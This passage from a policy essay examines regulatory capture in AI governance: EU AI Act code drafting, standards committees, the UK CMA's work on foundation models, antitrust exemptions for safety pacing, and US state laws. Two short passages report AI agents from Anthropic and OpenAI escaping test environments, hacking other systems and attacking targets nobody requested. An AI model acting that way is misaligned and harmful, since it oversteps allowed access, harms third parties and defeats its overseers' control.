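The chairs could instead have decided on legal grounds that large-scale discrimination did not belong on the list. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the highest capabilities, but even a fairly simple program that sorts job applications can discriminate on a large scale. A critic might answer that one advanced model used by thousands of employers would spread the same bias much further than any simple program.

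The change met strong opposition. 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) is a joint letter against making it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and risks from child sexual abuse images. De La Feld's *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (2025) reports that Reporters Without Borders walked out, denouncing "the exorbitant weight of industry". Members of the European Parliament who had helped to write the Act also protested, according to Fortune (2025).

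The final code restored part of what the objectors had lost. It names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These developers must also draw up their own list of further systemic risks, considering fundamental rights and public health, among other things. Considering discrimination is therefore no longer optional, but the developer still decides whether the risk is serious enough to count as systemic.

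*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that compulsory third-party risk assessments contradicted the Act, could expose intellectual property and would create bottlenecks. The final code still requires qualified independent evaluators to test a model for each systemic risk before release, in addition to the developer's own tests. A developer is exempt if it shows that the model is at least as safe as one whose risks are already acceptable, or if it searches for evaluators in good time and finds none.

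Both exceptions have sensible uses, since paying to retest a trivial update achieves little and good evaluators are scarce. But the developer is the first to judge whether each exception applies, and it also picks the evaluator. The duty's effectiveness will depend on how often the AI Office questions those choices.

Researchers who wanted stronger evaluation also made requests that failed. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) proposed a vetted body of independent researchers to set and update standards for model tests, supported by commitments in the code. They noted that rephrasing questions can substantially change a model's score, so a developer with no standard to follow has some freedom to choose a test that makes its model look good. The code did not create this body but has a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and whose members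 are the companies that signed. The Act provides for a separate scientific panel that could do some of the work proposed for the independent body.

Developers pushed hardest on copyright and gained most there. The second draft called for due diligence on datasets that developers got from third parties. The industry paper proposed reducing this to "reasonable efforts", and the third draft used those words. The final version omits the measure. The text moved back in authors' favour on infringing output. The third draft called for reasonable efforts to limit it, while the final code requires "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards.

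The same industry paper criticised the second draft's key performance indicators, and the third draft omitted them. The chairs said they had sharpened the reporting duties instead, and their drafting principles warned against proxy metrics that companies could get around. For example, a developer required to run 50 safety tests could choose easy ones. The chairs may simply have agreed with the objection.

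The paper also called detailed disclosure of energy use disproportionate. In 2026 a member of the European Parliament complained that the Act requires developers to record their models' energy consumption, while the code seems to excuse them from doing so in some circumstances. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission replied that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate. If the complaint is right, this small clause is a more plausible example of capture than the one on discrimination. People disagree about what the public interest requires on discrimination, but the legislature had already decided what to require on energy, and the code would fall short of that decision. A finding of capture would still require evidence that lobbying was the cause.

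The chairs finished the text without publishing a fourth draft for comment, so outsiders cannot fully trace the last round of changes. Ten days before the code was published, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access near the end. It is unclear whether the energy clause and the missing copyright measure came from those conversations. A published list of late meetings, with the changes each company asked for, would do much to answer that question.

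### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. It had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and its chief lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes. The list contains no Chinese developer.

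The signatures of Google and Microsoft are weak evidence either way, because companies would sign either a captured code or a reasonable one. Meta's refusal suggests that the drafters did not give in to everything, although a company that makes impossible demands would refuse any code. Small European developers such as Pleias and LINAGORA also signed, which is some evidence against capture through strict rules. The code lets smaller firms give less detail in their safety reports, and the costly safety chapter does not apply to most of them.

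A voluntary code gives companies bargaining power that an ordinary regulation does not. Suppose a developer would have to spend €10 million to prove by other means that it complies with the Act. Other things being equal, it will sign any code that costs it less than that. If it expects officials to check so rarely that €3 million would be enough, the drafters must bring the cost of the code below €3 million or lose the signature. Weak enforcement of the Act therefore leads to a less demanding code, even if the drafters are completely independent.

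One civil-society representative told the campaigners, "If they [developers] don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke." The American government wrote to the Commission to oppose the code, and Bloomberg reported that it also pressed for a pause in applying the Act. Such pressure can make it easier for developers to refuse to sign, which strengthens their negotiating position even if it persuades none of the drafters. The Commission encouraged developers to sign by offering signatories a lighter administrative burden and a year of lenient treatment.

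### The standards committee

A different body, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), writes the EU's technical standards for AI. Two private European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set it up in June 2021. It is currently writing standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that helps select job applicants, and not for foundation models as such. But many of those systems will run on foundation models, and the code's third draft described the code as a possible bridge to a future standard.

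The process starts with a request from the Commission. National standards bodies appoint experts, who draft the standard in working groups and try to reach consensus. The draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone may comment through a national body, and the national bodies normally take a formal vote. The Commission then reviews the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. If a company follows a cited standard, authorities assume it complies with the matching parts of the Act, which is called a "presumption of conformity".

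*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports more than 1,000 contributing experts in five working groups. Their employers are harder to establish. The European Commission, citing a questionnaire the committee had sent to its members, told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half. Corporate Europe Observatory had earlier counted 143 members and put 55% of them in companies or consultancies and only 9% in civil society.

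These figures conflict less than they seem to. The campaigners' count leaves 45% for everyone else, and the difference between that and "more than half" could easily come from how each side classified consultants, who may describe themselves as independent but have developers as clients. Outsiders cannot check this, because the committee's internal platform records only which national body appointed each expert. The code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from meetings, and working documents are confidential.

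The Commission refused to impose the conflict-of-interest rules it applies to its own expert groups. Those rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI developer, so the committee would lose the people who know how the systems work. That is a fair objection to banning conflicted members, but not to publishing their names. The Commission's other argument, that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, shows how awkward it is for private organisations that sell documents to write part of the law. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the continuing court dispute over whether the public must pay to read finished standards.

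There is evidence that the Commission scrutinizes the committee's work. Commission officials attend its meetings, and a dozen of them reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found several problems. They also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, could not satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system because it rested on a different idea of risk. Companies could already buy and follow that standard, which would have given a captured reviewer an easy excuse to accept it.

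The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records her decision of 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and agreed that the Commission reviews the standards in substance, but urged it to use its existing means to get more openness from the standards bodies. In April she had written that the committee's agendas, minutes and membership raised significant issues, because the standards become part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights.

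### Why a published draft favours those with staff

Everyone has the same right to comment on a published draft, but some have more staff time to do it than others. If a useful response to one draft standard takes an expert ten working days, ten drafts take 100. A company with 20 people on AI policy can divide that work among them. For a charity with one such person, it takes nearly half the working year, and the drafts will be full of terms that the company's engineers use every day but the charity's expert may not know.

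The incentives differ even more than the resources. Imagine a clause that would save one developer €50 million and cost ten million people €5 each, so that the total gain equals the total loss. A good comment with a 1% chance of changing the clause is worth €500,000 to the developer and five cents to each of the others, so the developer will hire a lawyer and most of the ten million will never hear of the clause.

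The EU tries to correct this by giving four organisations, which represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, a total of about €4.2 million a year for work on standards of every kind. This is a milder version of the publicly funded opposition that some American states provide in utility cases. The small-business organisation leads the working group that drafts some of the main AI standards, and the consumer organisation has experts in every group. The environmental organisation mostly just monitors the AI work. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) described measures of October 2025 to speed up late standards by using small drafting groups and, in some cases, skipping the formal vote. Small groups finish sooner, but an organisation with only one expert may not have a seat in them.

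The best-known measurement of who benefits from written comments comes from the United States, where federal agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and consider the responses. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), the political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. They recorded whether each commenter wanted more or less regulation, and whether the final rule contained more or less regulation than the proposal.

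Business interests had sent about 57% of the comments and public-interest groups about 6%. Final rules tended to move in the direction that business commenters wanted, and business had more influence when it sent a larger share of the comments on a rule. Other commenters had no comparable effect. Influence was therefore unequal, even though the procedure was open and the agencies were legally obliged to consider everyone's comments.

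The study does not show that the agencies were captured. Companies may have sent better evidence, and a change that made a rule cheaper to follow without weakening its protections would count as business influence in these data. The rules also drew little notice outside the affected industries. The EU code, by contrast, attracted press coverage and letters from members of parliament, and between the third draft and the final text critics regained some of what they had lost. Technical standards for AI look much more like the rules that Yackee and Yackee studied, so business will probably do better there than it did with the code. The study also could not measure what happened before a proposal appeared, which is when the EU's developers had their first workshop.

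### Powers since August, duties postponed

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives developers that saw little danger in ignoring the code more reason to follow it, but only if they expect the Commission to impose fines.

The first sign of possible enforcement came on 4 December, when Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Both had also signed the code and attended the drafting, so an investigation would be evidence against the idea that taking part had won them leniency. But the plan might not lead to penalties, and public alarm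 about the incidents would put pressure on even a captured regulator to act.

If the Commission later drops the cases, that will not prove capture either, because it may have a legal reason. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and therefore does not cover the tests. A heavy fine would not rule out capture, since European developers would benefit from strict treatment of their American rivals, though there is no evidence that they asked for it. The Commission could answer much of this suspicion by publishing its reasons, including the legal ones, whichever way it decides.

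The delay to the rules for high-risk systems looks more like a victory for industry. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, came six days before the main duties for these systems were due to start. It postponed those duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compares the Commission's original proposals with the positions of large technology companies and their associations, and presents the overlap as a sign of industry influence.

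The overlap is relevant, but the late standards offer another explanation. JTC 21 was behind schedule, and the Commission told the Ombudsman in February that it was concerned about the delay and was looking for other ways to help companies comply. Without standards, a small firm selling recruitment software would have had to work out how to meet the Act's general requirements itself, or pay someone to do it. Even without any lobbying, a government might have given that firm more time. It might also have issued its own specifications, as the Act allows, but the Commission said it was not planning to. The amendment left the duties for general-purpose models in force, which would be surprising if the developers of those models had dictated it, although they do benefit when their customers face fewer rules.

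If companies help to write the standards, and late standards justify a postponement, then companies that want a postponement have a reason to prolong the drafting. They could do this by raising another technical objection at each meeting, and some of the objections would be valid. Outsiders could not distinguish this from the delay caused by seeking consensus among a thousand experts or by including trade unions and consumer groups. The minutes might show who delayed which standard, but they are not public.

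## Working with competition regulators: the UK Competition and Markets Authority

The House of Lords committee's safeguards included close work with the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). A competition authority has salaried economists, legal powers to demand documents and a duty to look for whatever keeps newcomers out of a market, whereas people who comment on a draft rule have to find the time and money themselves.

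### What a competition authority can and can't see

An official who writes safety rules thinks first about accidents, and may consider £6 million a reasonable price for a licence without asking which developers could pay it. The CMA's staff would start with that question, because the CMA has a legal duty to promote competition for the benefit of consumers. Rivals and customers also bring them complaints, so they hear from the companies that a rule would hurt.

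The CMA may also find evidence of companies' motives for supporting regulation. When it examines a deal, it typically reads internal documents about the reasons for the deal and the companies' plans, according to Cooley's *UK Antitrust Enforcer Outlines Growing Concerns for AI Foundation Model Markets* (2024). These documents could show that a company backed a safety rule because it expected its rivals to fail the test. But lobbying for a rule that shuts out competitors is generally lawful, and the CMA cannot strike down an Act of Parliament and can only advise ministers against a captured law.

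The CMA is much less useful against capture through weak rules. Competition gives customers a choice of models, but a dangerous model can also harm people who never chose to use one. Suppose each developer independently has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. The chance of at least one accident is about 3% with three developers and about 11% with 12. Competition might lower each developer's risk if customers leave careless suppliers, or raise it if developers skip tests to launch first. Fully opening the market could therefore make the public less safe.

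The CMA also enforces consumer law, and since April 2025 it has been able to fine companies directly for breaking it. This power would help if a developer misled customers about its model's safety, but it would do little about an honest developer whose model can help someone make a weapon.

### Ninety partnerships

The CMA opened its review of foundation models in May 2023 and proposed seven non-binding principles that September, according to SCL's *CMA issues report on foundation models* (2024). They included access to necessary inputs, a diversity of business models, fair dealing, and accountability of developers for what their models produce. At that stage the CMA thought the market might turn out well or badly.

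By April 2024, the CMA was more worried and had identified three connected risks: companies that control critical inputs may protect themselves by restricting access, companies that already dominate consumer or business markets may steer customers' choices, and partnerships may strengthen both kinds of power. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, compared the situation with the rise of a few powerful online platforms. Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA publishes update on its initial review into AI foundation models* notes that the CMA had found 90 partnerships and investments involving just six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

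These links also matter for capture. A developer that rents computing power from an investor may hesitate to oppose that investor in public. If four of the ten developers responding to a consultation depend on the same cloud company, officials may be hearing fewer independent opinions than they think. The CMA's map of partnerships could help them decide which responses to give less weight, though the CMA drew it up for a different purpose.

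### Four inquiries and no remedies

The CMA looked into the best-known partnerships under merger law, which applies only if one company gains at least "material influence" over another and the deal is large enough.

| Deal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | Cleared, September 2024 | It counted as a merger but posed no realistic threat to competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | No jurisdiction, September 2024 | Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined market share were too small |
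| Google and Anthropic | No jurisdiction, November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | No jurisdiction, March 2025 | Microsoft had held material influence since 2019 but had not moved up to control |

The Inflection decision set the most useful precedent. Microsoft had hired nearly all of Inflection's staff, including the co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and licensed its technology without buying the company. The CMA treated this as a merger, which made it harder for large companies to avoid scrutiny by hiring a rival's staff instead of buying its shares.

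None of the four inquiries led to a remedy, but this doesn't show that the CMA was weak. Without money from Amazon and Google, Anthropic might have been a much weaker competitor to OpenAI. A senior CMA official also warned that the OpenAI decision was not a clean bill of health for the partnership. But merger law is poorly suited to studying political influence, because an investor that falls well short of controlling a company can still want the same exemption as that company and pay for some of the lobbying.

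### Powers over search and phones

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gave the CMA a more flexible power from January 2025. The CMA can designate a very large company as having "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity if the company has substantial and entrenched market power there and a position of strategic significance. It can then set rules for that company's conduct and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them. In 2024, the CMA suggested productivity software and mobile devices as priorities because many people would reach foundation models through them.

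The first designation, in October 2025, covered Google's general search service. The CMA included AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results, but left out Google's Gemini assistant and said it would keep that decision under review. Later that month it designated Apple's and Google's mobile platforms. In January 2026 it proposed that Google let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews without disappearing from ordinary search results.

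These measures concern how AI is distributed more than how models are developed. They may reduce the risk of capture indirectly, because a company with less market power has less to gain by protecting it. But the designation process also gives companies something to lobby over. Google would benefit from keeping Gemini outside the designation, just as a developer would benefit from a higher computing threshold in the EU's AI Act.

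The CMA coordinates this work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum with the Information Commissioner's Office (which enforces data protection law), the communications regulator Ofcom, and the Financial Conduct Authority. The forum has published joint research on how algorithms can cause harm and how to audit them. In April 2024 it opened a one-year pilot in which a company with a new AI or digital product could ask a question that involved more than one regulator and receive a single free, informal answer. The forum published anonymised versions of the answers for others to use.

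This probably helped small companies, which can't afford a separate lawyer for each regulator. But the forum cannot make rules, and its joint work on AI has consisted of research, advice and coordination, which did not amend any binding rule. The AI Security Institute is not a member. To catch both kinds of capture, a forum would need someone who could object that a rule was too weak to prevent an accident and someone who could object that newcomers couldn't afford to comply with it.

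### A chair from Amazon

On 21 January 2025 the government replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr. According to Civil Service World's *Ministers oust CMA chair*, Gurr ran Amazon's British business from 2016 to 2020 and, when appointed, led the Natural History Museum and chaired the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The UK government's *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA* (2025) presented the change as part of a push for economic growth.

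Ministers described Bokkerink's departure as a resignation and said the Prime Minister expected regulators to play their part in growth, according to the statement recorded in UK Parliament's *The Competition and Markets Authority* (2025). The Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, was franker the next day in Davos. Alliance News' *UK CMA boss stepped down over "different approach", says chancellor* (2025) reports her saying that Bokkerink had a different strategic approach from the government and had recognised the need to make way for somebody who shared its mission.

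The government had a reasonable case. Slow or unpredictable merger inquiries can put off investors, including those who fund start-ups in the hope of selling them. Elected ministers are entitled to set economic priorities. A chair who has run a large technology business may also recognise when such businesses are making excuses, and Gurr had left Amazon more than four years earlier.

Bokkerink warned against competition authorities becoming "vulnerable to short-term expediency or vested interests", Retail Week reported, and argued that fair competition was itself a route to growth. The CMA had already tried to satisfy ministers before a new chair replaced him on 21 January. According to the law firm Willkie, the CMA had set up a Growth and Investment Council and written to the government on 13 January to say that it was "fully supportive" of the focus on growth. ION Analytics' *CMA chair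 removal heightens uncertainty around pro-growth pivot* describes surprise among competition specialists and quotes the Business Secretary's wish for regulators to supercharge the economy with "pro-business decisions".

Daily Sabah's *UK ousts chair of antitrust body for failing to back growth agenda* described the chair's removal as a sign that British efforts to rein in large technology companies could be fading. When the CMA closed its Microsoft and OpenAI inquiry six weeks later, the campaign group Foxglove pointed out that the regulator had spent more than a year on the case and dropped it soon after a former Amazon executive arrived.

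The CMA's decisions do not clearly show capture, despite the awkward timing. It had already cleared or closed the other three cases under Bokkerink. In January 2025, Microsoft had also loosened its hold on OpenAI's supply of computing power, which weakened the argument that it had gained control of OpenAI. A week after Gurr's appointment, an independent group within the CMA provisionally recommended that the authority consider using its new powers against Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing, and the group confirmed the recommendation in July. The CMA also made the search and mobile designations under Gurr.

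The pressure may still have had an effect. In the economic model of the silent official, ministers had cut the reward for reporting a problem. Anyone at the CMA could now see that a chair might lose the job for being too strict, while no minister had removed one for being too lenient. Any effect would be in the cases that the CMA never opened, which outsiders cannot count.

Macfarlanes' *Confirmation of CMA permanent chair highlights the political tightrope* describes how ministers later gave the CMA a new "strategic steer" asking it to support the "overriding national priority" of growth. The CMA responded with a programme to improve its pace, predictability, proportionality and process. Gurr became permanent chair, though Macfarlanes notes that the approval came with reservations about the appointment and concerns about the CMA's approach to enforcement.

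The Grocer reports that his review led the government to consult on how the CMA reaches its decisions. One proposal would move decisions in the most serious merger cases from panels of independent members to committees of the CMA's board. This might make the decisions quicker and more consistent, but it would also take them from people who are harder to pressure and give them to a board whose chair ministers have shown they can replace. One of these independent panels had made the recommendation about Amazon.

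There is no evidence that an AI company asked for Bokkerink's removal, so the episode does not meet the two-part test for capture. But it shows that the CMA depends on the government whose AI policy it would be checking. If developers persuaded ministers that a particular rule was good for growth, those ministers would also tell the CMA what growth requires.

### A licence for twelve developers

A competition impact assessment is the usual way to find out whether a proposed rule would harm competition. The CMA's guidance for policymakers, like a toolkit from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sets out four questions: whether the measure would limit the number or range of suppliers, their ability to compete, their incentive to compete, or the choices and information available to customers.

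A hypothetical rule bars anyone from selling a foundation model in Britain without a licence. The licence costs £6 million a year and takes nine months to obtain, and each applicant must file its launch plans with a board run by the industry. Of the twelve developers that sell models in Britain, five earn less than £6 million a year there, so they leave. The nine-month wait limits developers' ability to compete, because a newcomer's answer to a rival's model might be out of date before it goes on sale. The board weakens their incentive to compete, since developers that know their rivals' launch dates can slow down. Customers lose five suppliers but gain test results they can compare, so the answer to the fourth question is mixed.

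An assessor would then look for a version that harms competition less. A public official who keeps the plans confidential could easily replace the industry board. A bigger change would be to license only models that fail an initial test for dangerous abilities. Suppose customers spend £2 billion a year on models, a serious accident would cost £5 billion, and the chance of one without licensing is 3% a year. Licensing every model would reduce that chance to 1% and raise prices by 3%, while the narrower licence would reduce it to 1.2% and raise prices by 1%.

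| Option | Developers remaining | Extra cost to customers | Expected accident losses avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | 12 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Licence for every model | 7 | £60m | £100m | £40m |
| Licence for dangerous models only | 11 | £20m | £90m | £70m |

An assessor who considered only competition would recommend no licence. When accident losses are included, the broad licence is better than none, and the narrow one is better still. The broad licence costs customers £40 million (0.8% of £5 billion) more than the narrow one, so it would be the best choice only if covering the remaining models cut the annual risk by more than another 0.8 percentage points. In the example, covering them cuts the risk by only another 0.2 points.

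The CMA could estimate the number of developers and the effect on prices, but the accident probabilities would have to come from a body like the AI Security Institute. As in the Regulatory Policy Committee's reviews, the costs would be easier to measure than the benefits. A developer could exploit that, and could also lobby over which abilities count as dangerous. Still, if the assessment were published, the developer would have to argue about a number that others can check.

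### When governments take the advice

Since 2015 the CMA has had an explicit power to send ministers written recommendations on how proposed legislation would affect competition. It must publish these recommendations, but ministers can ignore them. The research on how often governments take this kind of advice is old or comes from competition authorities themselves, and it doesn't cover AI.

In the 1980s the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent many comments on proposed rules to state and federal officials. The legal scholar Arnold Celnicker surveyed the recipients and reported in 1989 that a substantial share of the comments had at least a moderate effect. The Italian competition authority checks whether public bodies follow its advice and has usually put its success rate at around half or somewhat more. Both results depend on the judgement of people with a stake in the answer. An authority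 can also improve its success rate by recommending only what ministers already want to do.

Governments have acted more consistently when money was at stake. In 1995 Australian governments began reviewing about 1,800 laws that restricted competition. An independent council assessed their progress, and the federal government made payments to states that carried out the reforms. Ten years later, governments had finished reviewing roughly 85% of those laws and had made any reforms the reviews called for. Greece adopted most of the 329 changes that the OECD recommended in 2013 while its international lenders were pressing it to do so.

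Neither arrangement is likely for British AI policy, but Parliament could adopt a less demanding rule. A minister who rejected the CMA's advice on an AI bill would have to publish the reasons before the vote. This would resemble the public answers to a red team's criticisms, and it would have the same weakness if the minister had a safe majority.

### Permission to slow down

Competition law can hinder safety, because two developers who agree to delay a dangerous model are agreeing to restrict what they sell, as members of a cartel do. Vipra and Korinek therefore called in 2023 for competition authorities to publish guidance on which safety agreements AI companies may make. Felstead (2026) argued in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that American policymakers already had the tools to reassure the companies.

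Just Security points out that American agencies often take months to tell a company whether a planned collaboration is lawful. The Frontier Model Forum helps its members share some information in the meantime, but it includes no start-ups or smaller companies, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) is not a member. A safety agreement among its members could leave out the companies that a rule shaped by regulatory capture would hurt.

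The first request of 2026 was fairly narrow. In July Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill to let developers share information about threats such as foreign adversaries stealing or weaponising American models. Under the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), companies would have to notify the Department of Justice in writing before any coordinated action and would bear the burden of proof. Price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets would remain illegal. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

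Fortune (2026) reported that in late July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. In September Anthropic's chief executive went further, proposing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also argued that what might go wrong with more capable systems was shown by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He wrote that some of this coordination between companies would require government support.

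Amodei's critics saw a cartel in the AI companies' bid for antitrust exemptions. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. By October the Trump administration was calling the bid "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it "a ruse". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) granted that Amodei might be sincere but noted that his company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

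Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends partly on its design. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some scale of ability and a rival's scores 80. If both may improve by at most 10 points a year, they will reach 120 and 100 after two years, and the leader will keep its advantage. If neither may exceed 110 for two years, a rival that gains 15 points a year will catch up. Amodei wrote that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The problem he had in mind is real, because a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful one, but a competition authority should ask whose advantage the agreement would preserve.

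On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They claim that the companies coordinated to slow development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely on public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company did not intend to wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

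The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited that case in arguing against letting agencies trade competition for other benefits. The Chamber, a business lobby, asked its panel whether safety cooperation needed special protection. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One expert noted a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

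Britain already has a template for such guidance. In October 2023 the CMA explained how it would treat agreements between companies on environmental sustainability. For measures against climate change, it is willing to count the benefits to all British consumers, not only those who buy the product. Companies can ask for its informal view of a plan, and it does not expect to fine those that did so openly and followed its advice. The same reasoning applies quite well to delaying a dangerous model, which would also benefit everyone.

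The CMA would need technical help to judge whether a model was dangerous enough to justify a delay. It could insist on conditions that a cartel would dislike, such as an expiry date, outside verification, a ban on sharing prices or launch plans, and terms that let smaller developers join. Its approval would not protect anyone from a lawsuit in California, where the leading developers face more legal risk.

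In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) moved from coordination towards legislation, with speed limits and pacing among its five principles. If a law set the pace for every developer, rivals would have less need to agree on one among themselves, and the public could see the terms. The companies would then have a strong reason to lobby over where the limit fell, so a competition authority could be most useful while the limit was still in draft.

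## American frontier AI laws and accusations of capture from both sides

American states have passed laws for the most advanced AI models, so readers can compare accusations of capture with what lawmakers wrote. California's legislature passed a demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a lighter one, SB 53, in 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Some critics say AI companies wanted strict rules that would shut out their rivals, while others say the companies wanted weak rules or none.

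### Bootleggers and Baptists

The first accusation is that the leading laboratories talk up the dangers of AI to obtain rules that start-ups and developers of open models cannot meet. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Marc Andreessen, a founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had made a similar argument in 2023, using the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists".

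The phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" comes from American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited when the lawful shops closed. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear an AI catastrophe, and the bootleggers are executives who would make more money if regulation shielded them from competitors.

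The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, accepts that many safety advocates are sincere and argues that their alliance with large companies can form without collusion. Large companies have already paid the fixed cost of organising politically, while people who have yet to found a company have no lobbyist. The institute also thinks competition makes capture more tempting to established firms, which might well want the state to protect them from rivals. It reports that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80% since 2023 and that the technical lead has passed between five or six companies.

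The institute's remedy is less convincing. It would rely on insurers, certifiers and voluntary standards bodies, which would lose customers if their assurances proved worthless. But many victims of a cyberattack will not be customers of the company whose model made it possible. The institute's examples also include credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of mortgage securities and, before the 2008 crash, gave top ratings to securities that later failed.

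The theory of regulatory capture also fits almost any safety law that a company supports. If a company would back the same rule for sincere or cynical reasons, its support doesn't show whether the rule is bad. Judging the rule requires looking at who pays for it and whom it protects.

The columnist Timothy Carney shares the complaint but rejects the word "capture". In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026), he argues that big business doesn't need to capture these regulations because it created them. Under the two-part test, a rule that harms the public because of industry's influence is captured whether companies invented it or took it over later.

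Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Sacks that start-ups were among his company's most important customers, and that it had supported SB 53 partly because the bill spared smaller firms. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already answered a similar charge in *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis of the bill of that name. The committee pointed out that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train, required no licence, and called for tests much like those the developers said they already ran.

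### Lobbyists and election committees

The opposite accusation is that AI companies spend money to prevent, weaken or override regulation. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the Project On Government Oversight, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, up 22% from the previous quarter and nearly 60% from a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

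Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is an exaggeration, because Anthropic, one of the three companies, has asked for binding rules. Lobbying disclosures record how much a company spends but not whether it wants a bill to be stricter or weaker, so they can't settle a dispute between people who accuse the same companies of opposite aims.

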